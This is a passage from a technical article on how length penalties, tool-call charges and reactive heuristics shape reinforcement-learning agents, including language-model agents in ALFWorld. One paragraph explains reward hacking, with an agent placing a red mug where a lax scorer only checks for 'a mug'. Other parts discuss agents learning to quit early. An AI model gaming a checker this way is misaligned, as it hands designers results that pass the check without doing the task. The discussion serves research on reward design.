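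Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) demonstrated this with a three-state example in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. Under the positive formula, these two moves earn 0.301 and 0.477, and a move back from state 2 to state 1 earns about 0. At γ = 0.99, the expert's return is 0.77. An agent that goes back once before finishing makes two extra moves and earns a higher return of 1.06.

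The same bias helped on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends when it falls. Kostrikov and colleagues replaced the discriminator with one that always output 0.5, which gave the robot a constant reward for staying up. The robot reached about a third of the expert's score without any expert examples. But the positive formula failed completely on a robot-arm task that required speed, even with 600 human demonstrations.

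AIRL, a related method, uses rewards that can be positive or negative. At the start of training, the discriminator easily tells the agent from the expert, so most rewards are negative, and agents often learned to end the episode early instead of imitating the expert. Kostrikov and colleagues fixed both biases by having the discriminator learn a reward for the state after the episode ends, where earlier methods had implicitly set the reward to zero. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) points out that a difficulty remains when an episode can end in several ways and only some of them complete the task.

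### Charging for tool calls

Language-model agents often pay for each use of a tool, such as a web search. For these agents, giving up usually means answering from memory, which sometimes works. Suppose an answer from memory is right with probability p, and k calls raise this to q. With a charge of c per call, making the calls is better only when

c < (q − p)/k

Any charge per call makes dropping the calls the best policy when they add nothing, as the designer intended. But if a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and three calls raise the chance of one from 0.6 to 0.9, a charge above 0.1 per call also leads the agent to drop calls it needs.

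Agents make many unnecessary tool calls. In *CARE-PO* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a judge model labelled 68% of the calls as removable in 221 attempts by two Qwen3.5 models at GAIA, a set of long research questions. An earlier method, presented in *Acting Less is Reasoning More!* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2025), cut calls by up to 68.3% with comparable accuracy.

Ye and colleagues retrained models with their own implementation of that method, and the results depended on the task. On GAIA, a 4-billion-parameter model cut its calls from 8.27 to 4.14 per question, mostly by dropping useless ones, and its success rate stayed about the same (27.5% before, 28.1% after). On HotpotQA, where most questions require two facts, the same trained model dropped calls it needed. Its calls fell from 2.89 to 0.77 per question, and its success rate fell from 45.2% to 30.6%.

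After 300 training steps, the 27-billion-parameter model had almost entirely stopped calling tools, averaging 0.01 calls per attempt. In a longer run, it also ended up making none, and its success rate in training fell. Ye and colleagues point to the method's target, which is the fewest calls in any correct attempt in the group. This target falls as the model makes fewer calls. Once every attempt makes no calls, the penalty no longer distinguishes between them, so it doesn't push the model back toward using tools. Language models penalized for the length of their reasoning can similarly collapse to very short answers.

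CARE-PO instead sets a budget for each training task beforehand, usually 3 to 5 tool calls. It multiplies the reward for a correct answer by a factor between 0.5 and 1.5 that falls as the agent uses more of the budget. Missing evidence also counts against the budget, so a correct guess without any calls gets the same factor as a correct answer that used the whole budget. The more accurate of these two strategies therefore has the higher expected reward. None of the three models trained this way stopped calling tools.

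The 9-billion-parameter model still cut too many calls on some tasks. On GAIA, when the prompt asked for low effort, it made 3.42 calls per question, down from 8.26, and its success rate barely changed, although the judge labelled 21% of the removed calls as necessary. That loss may have been offset because the model hit its 20-call limit much less often, and attempts that hit the limit almost always failed. On the fact-combining benchmark 2Wiki, the same setting lowered success from 75.8% to 63.2%. This may be partly because Ye and colleagues trained only on tasks whose example solution used at least twice as many calls as the budget, so the model had little practice on tasks where every call mattered.

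*AdaTIR* (2026) adjusts its penalty to the difficulty of the problem. On AIME 24 competition problems, it reduced calls by 44.4% and raised accuracy by 6.6 percentage points over its baseline. In the same study, the method of Wang and colleagues lost accuracy. Penalized agents can also become more successful by wasting fewer actions. In *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026), an agent trained with a penalty saw fewer repeated observations, used fewer actions per episode and solved more games than one trained without it. However, each agent was trained only once.

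### Caps, allowances and charges for doing nothing

Designers can prevent quitting in several ways. The table applies them to the earlier example, in which an honest attempt takes 10 steps and succeeds 90% of the time.

| Reward design | Step penalty at which quitting becomes best |
|---|---|
| Plain step penalty | Above 0.1 |
| First 5 steps free | Above 0.18 |
| Extra charge of 0.5 for quitting on the first step | Above 0.156 |
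| Total penalty capped at 0.3 | Never |

Exempting a fixed number of steps from the penalty protects attempts that finish within that number, but it does little for longer tasks. If an honest attempt takes 100 steps, exempting five raises the step penalty above which giving up is the best policy only from 0.0091 to 0.0095. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) therefore scales the allowance to the task. For a task that needs 4 calls, the penalty applies only after 6, so an agent that makes only the necessary calls is not penalized. This requires the designer to know how many calls each task needs.

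An agent can easily avoid an extra penalty for an empty attempt if it can do something trivial before quitting. In the example, one idle step lowers the threshold from 0.156 to 0.1125, barely above the threshold for the plain penalty. A cap is more reliable, but a cap of 0.3 guarantees that trying is best only when the chance of success is at least 0.3. On a harder task, quitting may still be better.

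*RETROAGENT* (Zhu, Gan and colleagues, 2026) combines all three repairs and also penalizes length only when the agent succeeds. It trains a language model to plan how to make a target molecule from commercially available chemicals. A complete plan scores 1, minus one penalty for the number of calls to a model that proposes reactions and another for the depth of the plan. Each penalty is 0.02 for every unit beyond the first 20, up to a maximum of 0.3. A failed attempt scores −1, or −1.5 if the agent never makes a valid tool call. The agent also loses 0.05 for each turn with a faulty tool call or no call.

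Ignoring that small deduction, the worst possible success scores 0.4, so an attempt that succeeds with probability q averages at least −1 + 1.4q. This is better than giving up whenever q is above zero. The cap and the free allowance help keep successes well above failures, but the incentive to fail quickly disappears because the reward doesn't penalize the length of a failure. With no length penalty on failures, a group of four failures in which three agents search and one makes no valid call has returns of −1, −1, −1 and −1.5. The agent that made no valid call gets an advantage of −1.5 instead of +1.5.

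During training, the average attempt grew from about 12 turns to about 27 as the agent learned to sustain longer searches. After training, it solved 53.3% of 190 test molecules on the first try. Removing either penalty lowered the success rate by about 2 points, which is within the variation between runs. Doubling the rates and caps of both penalties lowered it to 48.3%. Even then, any success scored at least −0.2, well above a failure, so quitting was not the best policy. Zhu and colleagues attribute the drop to a more conservative search.

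## Why agents learn to react to visible objects

Even when the reward doesn't favor quitting, an agent may never learn to search. It may instead learn a simpler rule, which is to go to and take any object of the right kind that is in view, and otherwise to follow a default habit, such as trying the nearest door or stopping. This rule is a reactive heuristic on visible objects. It is reactive because each action depends only on the current observation, and a heuristic because it works often but not always.

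Two changes to the mug house would show whether an agent is following the heuristic or searching. First, suppose the task asks for a blue mug, and a red one is on the kitchen counter. An agent following the heuristic takes the red mug, while a searching agent leaves it alone. Second, suppose the counter is empty and the agent has just come back from an empty bedroom. An agent following the heuristic makes the same next move as it did before the trip, while a searching agent goes to the study.

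### Behaviour that looks the same

On ordinary training tasks, other kinds of behaviour can be hard to tell apart from the heuristic.

Taking the nearest mug is a good habit if any mug will do. The behavior is harder to judge when searching would work but incur too large a penalty. With a step penalty between 0.25 and 1, the best policy in the mug house is to fetch a visible mug and give up on a hidden one, which is what the heuristic does. This is a good habit if the penalty reflects how much the designer wants to avoid an extra step, but a shortcut if the designer added the penalty only to speed up training.

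A fixed routine is a sequence of actions that the agent repeats whatever it observes. An agent on a fixed routine walks past a mug that someone puts in its way, while an agent following the heuristic takes it. An agent with just enough memory to keep its place in a routine could also combine the two. It might tour the bedroom and then the study, taking any mug it sees, which would look like a real search. Starting the agent in an empty study would help tell the two apart, because a searching agent has no reason to return there, but a touring agent would return anyway.

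If the mug stood in the same spot on the counter in every training episode, an agent that memorised the route and one that reacts to seeing the mug will follow identical trajectories. Moving the mug to the windowsill shows which strategy the agent learned, because a memorised route still leads to the counter.

Reward hacking means earning the specified reward in a way the designer would reject. Suppose the task is to put the blue mug on the table, but the scoring program only checks for a mug. An agent that sees a red mug and puts it there is both reward hacking and following the heuristic of reacting to visible objects. If the program also checks the colour, the heuristic earns the reward only when the mug the agent takes happens to be blue, and taking the red one is a mistake rather than reward hacking.

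Goal misgeneralization is the hardest to distinguish from a heuristic of reacting to visible objects. An agent that steers skilfully around furniture to reach the wrong mug might be following the heuristic, or its goal might be to get the visible mug. The same doubt applies to agents that collect more keys than they can use in a maze of keys and chests. One test is to shut the mug in a cupboard while the agent is on its way. If the agent opens the cupboard, it was pursuing the mug, but if it falls back on its default habit, it was probably reacting to the sight of the mug.

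### An argument in four steps

The usual explanation for why agents learn the heuristic goes like this:

1. The heuristic is nearly optimal on the training tasks.
2. An untrained agent stumbles on short successes long before long ones.
3. Length pressure gives the short successes more credit.
4. Once short attempts dominate, the agent rarely makes longer ones, so training has little chance to reinforce them.

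Only the claim about credit involves length pressure. If the other three are enough, removing the length pressure will not remove the heuristic.

### How much the heuristic gives up

Suppose the target is in view in 90% of episodes, and an agent using the heuristic reaches it in one step. In the other 10%, an agent that had learned to search would need 20 steps and succeed 90% of the time. Without discounting, learning to search adds 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 to the heuristic's average return of 0.9. With γ = 0.95, a reward on the 20th step is multiplied by 0.95¹⁹ = 0.377, so learning to search adds only 0.034.

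The heuristic can even be the best policy. Suppose a visible object is the right one 35% of the time, and taking any object ends the episode. The alternative is again a 20-step search that finds the right object 90% of the time. The first step is not discounted.

| Discount factor | Take the visible object | Search for 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| 0.99 | 0.35 | 0.74 |
| 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
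| 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.12 |

The two strategies have equal returns at a discount factor of about 0.9515, so γ = 0.95 only just favours taking the visible object. If the search took 19 steps, searching would have the higher return. Without a discount, a step penalty above 0.029 also favours taking the visible object. The result also depends on the rule that a wrong choice ends the episode. If the agent could put a wrong object back and keep looking, taking the visible object first and searching afterwards would usually have a higher return than either strategy.

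These figures determine which policy is best, but training with GRPO may not produce that policy, because dividing by a group's standard deviation removes information about how much the attempts' returns differ. In a group where two attempts grab the visible object and two search successfully, with γ = 0.95, each grab gets an advantage of +0.87 if the visible object is right, and each search gets +0.87 if it is wrong. The object is wrong in 65% of tasks, so on balance training pushes towards searching, even though grabbing has the higher average return.

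### What memoryless policies can do

A reactive policy can fall short of the best possible performance when situations that look alike need different actions. Researchers call these policies memoryless and have studied their limits since the early 1990s. If the agent observes the whole state, a memoryless policy can always be optimal. It can also be optimal under partial observability if the same action is best in all situations that look alike.

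*Learning in a State of Confusion* (Crook and Hayes, 2003) gives an example from a grid of nine by six squares with walls and a goal. The agent sees only the eight squares around it, and three places look identical. It should go north in one, south in another, and either way in the third. Under the best memoryless policy, the agent goes north in all three, which is wrong in one place but adds few steps overall. *Using Eligibility Traces to Find the Best Memoryless Policy* (Loch and Singh, 1998) reports that an agent following this policy takes 416 steps to reach the goal, summed over all 46 starting squares, compared with 404 for an agent that always knows where it is.

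The same approach does badly in a grid from Russell and Norvig's textbook, which has a +1 exit and a −1 exit, when the agent can see only whether there is a wall on its left and on its right. The safe move in the square next to the −1 exit is north, but that square looks the same as two others, so the agent goes north in those too. In one of them, the top left corner, it keeps bumping into the wall until it happens to slip sideways. The best memoryless policy averages a reward of 0.024 per step, while a policy with memory gets 0.1108. When Loch and Singh let the agent use just its previous observation along with the current one, it reached 0.1124.

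There is no limit to how badly a memoryless policy can do. Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, a paper from 1994, prove this with two states that look identical and two actions, A and B. In each state, one action earns R and moves the agent to the other state, and the other action loses R and leaves it where it is. The action that pays in one state loses in the other. With R = 1 and γ = 0.95, the returns over an endless episode are:

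| Policy | Return |
|---|---|
| Sees which state it is in | 20 |
| Alternates A and B, starting with the wrong one | 18 |
| Tosses a coin at every step | 0 on average |
| Always takes the same action, starting with the right one | −18 |

Multiplying R by 100 multiplies every gap by 100. The coin is much better than the fixed action, as it was in the mug house, but remembering the last action recovers almost everything.

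Michael Littman showed in 1994 that finding the best memoryless policy is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case quickly. He also gave a maze in which the best memoryless policy is arbitrarily worse than the best policy with memory. Cohen and Parmentier (2022), in *Future memories are not needed for large classes of POMDPs*, cite both results but argue that researchers have been too quick to dismiss memoryless policies. In 60% of the benchmark problems they tried, the best memoryless policy came within 20% of the optimum. However, their policies can use a different rule at each time step, so the agent in effect has a clock. In the mug house, a clock is all that a searching agent needs. If the counter is empty at the start, the agent goes to the bedroom, and if it is back in the kitchen two steps later with empty hands, it goes to the study. A heuristic that reacts only to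 what is in view has no clock, so it would probably come within 20% of the optimum on fewer of the problems.

Memory can also fail to help when the agent uses it poorly. In an 89-state office with unreliable sensors, Loch and Singh's memoryless policy reached the goal in 77% of trials. Earlier methods that tracked a belief state reached it in 44.6%, or 58.6% for a hybrid, because they could only approximate the best use of that belief.

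These results support the claim that reacting to the current view is often nearly optimal, but whether the claim holds depends on the choice of tasks. A designer can make the claim true by putting most targets in view, or false by adding a few rooms that look alike.

### Short successes come first

An agent that picks among four actions at random has a 1/64 chance of producing a given 3-step sequence and a 1/4¹⁰ chance, or about one in a million, of producing a given 10-step sequence. If only one sequence of each length succeeds, the agent will have repeated the short one thousands of times before it first completes the long one.

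But many sequences of actions may succeed. On an open grid, a goal five squares east and five squares north has 252 shortest routes, so a random agent completes one of them in 10 steps about once in 4,200 attempts. A 10-step task that requires a particular key, then a particular door, then a particular drawer may have only one successful sequence.

*Spatial But Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning* (Vastola and Rajan, 2026) mathematically separates the effects of spatial and temporal reward sparsity. The agent learns by REINFORCE and gets almost all its reward for finishing close to a target. Learning time grows exponentially with the number of spatial dimensions and with the distance from the starting policy's endpoint to the target, relative to the target's effective size. It does not depend on the number of time steps. The agent first learns to reach the target and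 later straightens its path.

On this account, short successes come first because they are less specific, and length matters only when it makes success more specific. The model doesn't establish whether this holds for searches, though. Vastola and Rajan fix the journey's total duration, so adding steps divides the journey more finely without making it longer. Their agent also chooses all its movements after a single observation. An agent searching for a hidden mug must instead act on what it finds along the way, and one wrong turn can undo its earlier steps.

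An experiment by Liu and Borisyuk (2024), in *A Role of Environmental Complexity on Representation Learning*, shows how much an agent's first chance success matters. Their agents had to reach an invisible target in a walled arena within 200 steps. Performance stayed flat until an agent happened to reach the target, and then improved steeply. In some episodes, a gap in a wall offered a quicker route. Agents that encountered the open gap more often usually had their first success sooner.

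A language model has already been trained on text about kitchens, so it may open a cupboard on its first attempt. The one-in-a-million figure assumes random actions and therefore does not apply to it. A designer can instead measure how often the model completes a search before reinforcement learning begins.

### What length pressure adds to the credit

Early in training, a policy-gradient method reinforces a strategy roughly in proportion to its frequency times its return. In the example with one successful sequence of each length, the 3-step success is 16,384 times as frequent as the 10-step one. With γ = 0.95, its return is also 1.43 times as large (0.90 against 0.63). Discounting therefore raises the short strategy's lead from a factor of about 16,000 to about 23,000, so almost all of the lead comes from chance.

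Length pressure matters more once the agent can solve the same task in both short and long attempts. When all the attempts succeed, GRPO favours the short ones only if there is a length term. Ma and colleagues found that a discount harmed models of this sort, which could already solve many of the tasks.

The credit argument is weakest when the target is hidden, which is also when the heuristic does the most harm. Length pressure then has no short success to favour, though a step penalty still penalises quick failures less than slow ones.

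### Why longer attempts disappear

Suppose an agent walks past a visible object with probability 0.05. If a search requires it to pass three such objects before reaching the right one, it will succeed about once in 8,000 attempts. This low success rate results from a learned habit of reacting to visible objects, which earns high reward on most tasks and carries over to the others because the same network controls the agent on both.

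Liu and Borisyuk's experiment gives some idea of how rare a situation can be before an agent fails to learn it. The gap in the wall was open in a fixed share of training episodes, which differed between groups of agents. All the agents quickly mastered the usual route. After 6 million further steps, agents that had found the gap open in at least 30% of episodes used it nearly every time it was open, while those that had found it open in 10% used it only about half the time. Rarity slowed learning even though the agents had memory and both the discount and the 200-step limit favoured the gap, which was the quicker route. Liu and Borisyuk think longer training might have removed the difference.

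An agent can also get stuck because no single change helps. *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs* (van Zuijlen and Antunes, 2025) proves that its method for improving a memoryless policy never makes the policy worse, but may stop at one that only simultaneous changes at several time steps could improve. Suppose an agent in the mug house delivers a mug from the counter, stops if the counter is empty, and would also stop if it ever got to the bedroom. If only its choice in the kitchen changes, it walks to the bedroom and stops there, and if only its choice in the bedroom changes, it never gets there. Either way, it still earns 0 when the mug is hidden.

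Without a step penalty, the useless trip to the bedroom doesn't reduce the agent's reward, so random variation in training may lead the agent to try it and then learn the rest of the search. With a step penalty, the trip reduces the reward by c, so training discourages the first change that a search would need. A neural network may avoid this problem if it has learned to take mugs in general, not just mugs in the kitchen.

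You can't tell from reward curves whether an agent has stopped trying alternatives. *Don't Mask the Environment* (2026) compares two versions of an 8-billion-parameter model that were prepared differently before reinforcement learning. Their reward curves overlapped and ended at the same point, but their entropy, a measure of how varied a model's choices are, separated after about 20 updates and stayed apart. More variety isn't automatically better. In the same study, the model with the second-highest final entropy solved 22 test tasks, while another with lower entropy solved 24.

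### Shortcuts that form without length pressure

Agents also learn shortcuts without length pressure, which is the main objection to blaming it. A regularity in the training tasks is enough, as when every mug is on the counter. Attempts can also become shorter without a length term, so shorter trajectories don't prove that the reward contains one. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026), small language models learned to answer questions with a search tool under three reward formulas. Two gave partial credit for overlapping words, one of them with an additional reward for correct formatting, and the third rewarded only exact matches. Tool calls and response length fell as the reward rose under both partial-credit formulas, while tool calls stayed high under the exact-match formula. The set-up cut off responses that ran too long, which is a mild deadline,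 but it did so under all three formulas, so the cutoff alone does not explain the difference.

*Spurious Tool Use* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner case. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on 500 factual questions, which usually call for a web search, and 500 math problems, which usually call for running Python code. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, with no penalty for length or tool calls. They then added an irrelevant cue to every factual question. Cues included an instruction to put the final answer between tags, a label resembling an entry in a web index, and a tag reading "REFERENCE".

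After training, Yang and colleagues gave the model math problems with and without the cue. The table shows, in percentage points, how much the cue raised the share of problems on which the model searched the web.

| Cue in training | DeepMath problems | GSM8K problems |
|---|---|---|
| Answer tags | +21.7 | +9.5 |
| Web-index label | +19.9 | +39.2 |
| Reference tag | +7.7 | +20.1 |

In models trained without a cue, the same text changed the search rate by less than 2 points. Training with the cue had taught the model to react to something in view, much as an agent might react to a red mug. But this shortcut added a step, so length pressure cannot have caused it, and a penalty per call would have discouraged it.

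The cue did not have to be perfectly reliable. For the answer tags, Yang and colleagues varied the share of cued training questions that went with the search tool:

| Share of cued questions that went with search | Extra searches on DeepMath |
|---|---|
| 100% | +21.7 |
| 90% | +12.1 |
| 80% | +11.7 |
| 70% | 0.0 |
| 60% | +1.4 |
| 50% | +2.1 |

This looks like a threshold between 70% and 80%, but each figure comes from a single training run, so its position is uncertain.

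Cues that suggested code, such as the header of a Python notebook, had almost no effect when Yang and colleagues attached them to the math problems during training. Adding such a cue to a factual question raised the rate of needless Python calls by at most 1.4 points more than it did in models trained without the cue. Yang and colleagues attribute this to competence: the model wasn't getting better at using Python, so it had little success to associate with the cue. Over 30 training steps, accuracy on the math problems barely moved, while accuracy on the factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%. The meaning of the cue matters too, since attaching code cues to the factual questions instead raised needless searches by at most 3.5 points. The link to competence is plausible and fits the idea that training strengthens whatever accompanies success, but the evidence comes from only two tools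 and one model.

The repair was to subtract 0.5 from the reward for each tool call that a second language model judged unnecessary. The cue's effect on searching fell to at most 0.3 points, and with the answer tags present, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 81.6% to 91.8%. The penalty is a form of length pressure aimed at steps that don't help, since an attempt with an unnecessary call now scores lower than a shorter one with the same answer. Yang and colleagues report the repaired models' results only on math problems, where never searching is the right policy, so it is unclear whether the models still search when they need to. This matters because ordinary per-call penalties have led other models to drop calls they needed.

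### How to test whether length pressure is to blame

Yang and colleagues varied the regularity and left out the length term. An experiment on length pressure would have to vary both, using four groups of agents trained with and without a length term, and with and without a regularity that makes reacting to the visible object likely to be rewarded. Suppose that, with the regularity present, agents take a decoy in 30% of test episodes without the length term and in 45% with it. The length term then accounts for 15 percentage points, and the other 30 would be there without it.

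All four groups need the same starting network, training algorithm, memory, observations, time limit, rules for ending an episode and share of hidden targets. Each group also needs several training runs, because runs that differ only in their random seed can end several points apart.

Some differences are harder to remove. A length penalty changes the size and spread of the rewards as well as favouring short attempts, and GRPO is sensitive to spread. To control for this, the experimenter can give each attempt the penalty earned by another attempt chosen at random, which keeps the sizes of the penalties but removes their connection to length. Shorter attempts also give an agent less experience per episode. Matching the number of episodes leaves the agents under length pressure with fewer steps of practice, and matching the number of steps gives them more episodes, so the experimenter should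 run both comparisons. A discount needs extra care because it may be applied to the reward, to the division of credit between steps, or to both.

The final test should drop the length term and allow plenty of time, so that a long search carries no penalty. It should include visible decoys, hidden targets and rooms the agent has already checked. Average trajectory length is a poor measure of the shortcut, because an agent that searches efficiently also has short trajectories.

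If the length term makes agents use the shortcut more often, the experimenter still has to find out whether it changed the optimal policy or only made searching harder to discover. Calculating the returns of the shortcut and the search policy answers part of this question. Answering the rest requires training some agents from a policy that already searches. If these agents switch to the shortcut, training under that reward favours it even over a working search. If they keep searching, but agents trained from scratch never start, the obstacle is exploration, and a few demonstrations of a successful search may fix it without changing the reward.

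## What trained agents rely on in the ALFWorld household game

Language-model agents trained on ALFWorld, a simulated household, complete about nine tasks in ten. A short script with a fixed search order completes even more while observing almost nothing, so the agents' success rate doesn't show that they search carefully or notice the results of their actions.

### The game and its list of permitted actions

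Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues (2020) introduced the game in *ALFWorld*. The agent reads short descriptions of a room and replies with commands such as "open fridge 1". Its task may be to put an object somewhere, examine it under a lamp, put it away after cleaning, heating or cooling it, or put away two objects of the same kind. The game has 3,553 training tasks and two test sets. The 140 "seen" test games take place in training rooms with the objects rearranged, and the 134 "unseen" ones in new rooms.

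The opening description names the places in the room, such as cabinets, drawers and countertops, but not what they hold. The agent can go from any place to any other with one command. It sees what a place holds only after going there and, if the place is closed, opening it, so every task starts with a search. If a command fails, the game prints "Nothing happens."

Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, give their agents a new prompt at every step. It contains the task, the number of steps so far, the last two observations and actions, the current observation, and a list of the commands the game will currently accept. In one of their examples, an agent that has to clean a mug and put it in the coffee machine has just arrived at a dining table. The observation mentions a cup, a pepper shaker, a plate, a potato, a salt shaker, a soap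 bottle and a spoon. The list includes a command to take each of these but none to take a mug, so an agent could find out that there is no mug on the table without reading the observation.

This leak comes from the prompt format and would be easy to avoid. *EVOKE* (2026) also gives its agents a list of available actions. A prompt in *Test-Time Mixture of World Models for Embodied Agents in Dynamic Environments* (2026) instead has only general templates, such as "take [object] from [object]", which don't reveal where anything is.

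### A script that solves every unseen game

Chen and Chen (2026), in *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents*, tested how much an agent needs to observe. They wrote a script called Patrol, which counts how often each kind of object appears in each kind of place in the training games, then visits the most likely places first. At each stop it opens anything closed and checks only whether the target is there. Once it finds the target, it follows a fixed recipe for the type of task. In a task that required cleaning a bowl and putting it in a cabinet, Patrol checked cabinets 6, 5 and 4, found a bowl in cabinet 4, and finished in ten steps.

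Patrol solves all 134 unseen games, in 9.7 steps on average, and 138 of the 140 seen ones. ALFWorld's hand-written expert solves 90.3% of the unseen games and 83.6% of the seen ones, even though it has access to state information that players can't see. A second version of Patrol, which ignores the observations and looks for the target only in the action list, also solves every unseen game and 97.1% of the seen ones.

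Patrol's routine failed in two games. In one, the ladle was on the dining table, which came after 27 cabinets in the search order. In the other, the missing CDs were on a desk that shared a location with the drawer where the script already was. The command to go to the desk returned "Nothing happens.", and the script never inspected it.

Patrol's search needs even less memory than a search of the mug house. Every place in ALFWorld has its own name, so the agent can usually determine its next stop from its current location alone. An almost reactive policy can therefore carry out a complete search.

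### Interfering with what the agents read

Since success alone can't distinguish a careful agent from Patrol, Chen and Chen designed a set of tests called LOOKOUT. They ran whole games with the following changes:

- They emptied every observation in the prompt but left the action list intact.
- They added decoys to the list, so that at every place it offered to take the target, whether or not the target was there.
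- They made each action on an object fail with probability 0.3. They call these failures silent, although the game still replies "Nothing happens."
- They added a hint to the task naming a place where the target was, or one where it was not.

The scripts show what each test can detect. With decoys, the version of Patrol that reads the list tries to take the target at its first stop and then continues with the recipe, so its success falls to 18.7%. The version that reads observations still solves every game. With silent failures, that version's success falls to 33.6%, because it never checks whether an action worked. Cleaning a bowl and putting it away takes three actions on the bowl, each of which works 70% of the time, so all three work only 0.7³ = 34% of the time. If the script also repeats any action that gets the reply "Nothing happens.", its success returns to 100% and it takes fewer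 than two extra steps per game.

Chen and Chen then tested six language models, two without ALFWorld training and four trained on the game by reinforcement learning. Of the four, one learned with PPO, one with GRPO and two with GiGPO. Feng and colleagues' GiGPO extends GRPO by also comparing individual steps. The table gives the percentage of unseen games each model solved.

| Model | Unchanged | No observations | Decoys | Both | Silent failures | True hint | False hint |
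|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, 1.5 billion parameters | 3.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 9.0 | 0.0 |
| PPO, 1.5 billion | 50.7 | 25.4 | 42.5 | 9.7 | 41.8 | 73.9 | 34.3 |
| GRPO, 1.5 billion | 60.5 | 18.7 | 49.3 | 6.7 | 52.2 | 77.6 | 38.8 |
| GiGPO, 1.5 billion | 79.1 | 52.2 | 61.2 | 25.4 | 67.2 | 91.8 | 61.9 |
| Untrained, 7 billion | 18.7 | 9.7 | 19.4 | 8.2 | 10.4 | 36.6 | 3.0 |
| GiGPO, 7 billion | 91.8 | 74.6 | 83.6 | 23.9 | 87.3 | 99.3 | 64.9 |

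The strongest agent, GiGPO-7B, still solves three quarters of the games without observations. Adding decoys to the list lowers its success rate by only 8 points, but the rate falls to 23.9% when the agent has neither observations nor a reliable list. Either observations or a reliable list is enough for it to solve most games, so it does not rely on the list alone. The GRPO agent depends much more on observations, and its success rate falls by more than two thirds without them.

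Without the list, no agent solves any games, because the agents need it for the exact names. GiGPO-7B, for example, writes "coffee table 1" where the game requires "coffeetable 1". This result therefore reveals little about what the agents perceive.

Chen and Chen point out that decoys and silent failures never occur in training, so an agent may do badly because the situation is new to it, even if it can perceive the relevant facts. The same caveat could apply to the empty observations. Each agent also played each game only once, always choosing its most likely answer, so small differences mean little. GiGPO-7B's drop from 91.8% to 87.3% under silent failures is a difference of only six games.

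### Measuring a reaction to one changed fact

An agent can finish a game in spite of a misreading, so Chen and Chen also examined single decisions. They took 1,376 situations from games that the expert had solved, edited the prompts, and measured whether the agent's next action changed. Their measure, called responsiveness, is

R = σ[π(A | edited prompt) − π(A | original prompt)]

Here π is the probability that the agent chooses action A. The sign σ is +1 if the edit makes A correct and −1 if it makes A wrong.

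Suppose an agent looking for a bowl has just opened an empty cabinet. The edit puts a bowl in the cabinet, which makes taking it the correct action. Chen and Chen sampled eight answers to each prompt. If the agent takes the bowl in six of the eight answers to the edited prompt and in none of the eight answers to the original, its responsiveness is 6/8 − 0/8 = 0.75. The score is 1 for an agent that always follows the edit and 0 for one that ignores it.

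Other edits removed a visible target, showed a closed container as open and empty, or replaced the reply to a successful action with "Nothing happens." The first three columns average over all four kinds of edit, and the last column shows only the reaction to the false report of failure.

| Model | Only observation edited | Only list edited | Both edited | Reported failure, both edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
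| Untrained, 1.5 billion | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| PPO, 1.5 billion | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| GRPO, 1.5 billion | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| GiGPO, 1.5 billion | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| Untrained, 7 billion | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.01 |
| GiGPO, 7 billion | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.03 |

GiGPO-7B reacts more to the observation than to the list of commands, while the smaller GiGPO agent does the opposite. These two columns are a little hard to interpret, because editing one source makes it contradict the other. The prompt tells the agent to choose a command from the list, so an agent that sees a bowl but has no listed command to take it may be following instructions when it moves on.

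After an action fails, GiGPO-7B almost always continues as if it had worked. In the full games with silent failures, it repeated the failed action in only 13 of 403 cases. It usually recovered later, when the next command it needed was missing from the list of available commands. For instance, the list doesn't offer cleaning the bowl at the sink if the agent never picked it up. Discovering failures this late added 7.4 steps per game, which usually still fit within the 50-step limit.

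### A search routine with little checking

The simplest reactive heuristic would fail most ALFWorld games because the target is out of view at the start. GiGPO-7B behaves more like Patrol. It searches by default, visiting places until either source shows the target, which it then takes.

The evidence that this search follows a fixed order is indirect. Chen and Chen show that a fixed order is enough to solve the game, but not that the agents use one. Feng and colleagues provide further indirect evidence. During training, their 1.5-billion-parameter agent made eight attempts at each task. Early on, many attempts went in loops. By the 140th round, most states turned up six to eight times per group of eight attempts, which suggests that the attempts were following much the same path.

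The location hints test how well the agent can depart from its routine. In every unseen game, GiGPO-7B went first to the place named in the false hint, which is reasonable because an agent should normally use what it is told. The false hint lowered its score by 26.9 points, even though a wasted stop takes only a step or two out of 50. This may be because the hint stays in the task description while the prompt shows only the last two steps. A few steps after finding nothing, the agent has no record of the visit and may go back. Chen and Chen do not report how often this happened. On the seen games, the false hint lowered GiGPO-7B's score by 25.7 points but the smaller GiGPO agent's by only 2.8.

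Related work from 2026 has found other information that agents neglect. According to Chen and Chen, *Diagnosing task insensitivity in language agents* reports that agents keep pursuing the original goal after the instruction is corrupted. *When history fails to become experience* concerns agents that ignore a shuffled history, and *Agents explore but agents ignore* concerns agents that pass over solutions planted in their environment. Agents don't neglect all information, though, since GiGPO-7B follows a location hint every time.

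Models can have similar habits without any training on the game. *Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests Jev, a model that assigns a probability to each option on a list without writing out any reasoning. Jev tends to choose commands that mention an object or place named in the task. It chooses correctly 99% of the time when one of these commands is right, but 36% of the time when all of them are wrong. For example, when asked to put a clean knife in a drawer, it takes a dirty knife straight to the drawer. When a program adds the result of each command to the list, accuracy on decisions where all of these commands are wrong rises from 36% to 79%.

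### Did length pressure cause it?

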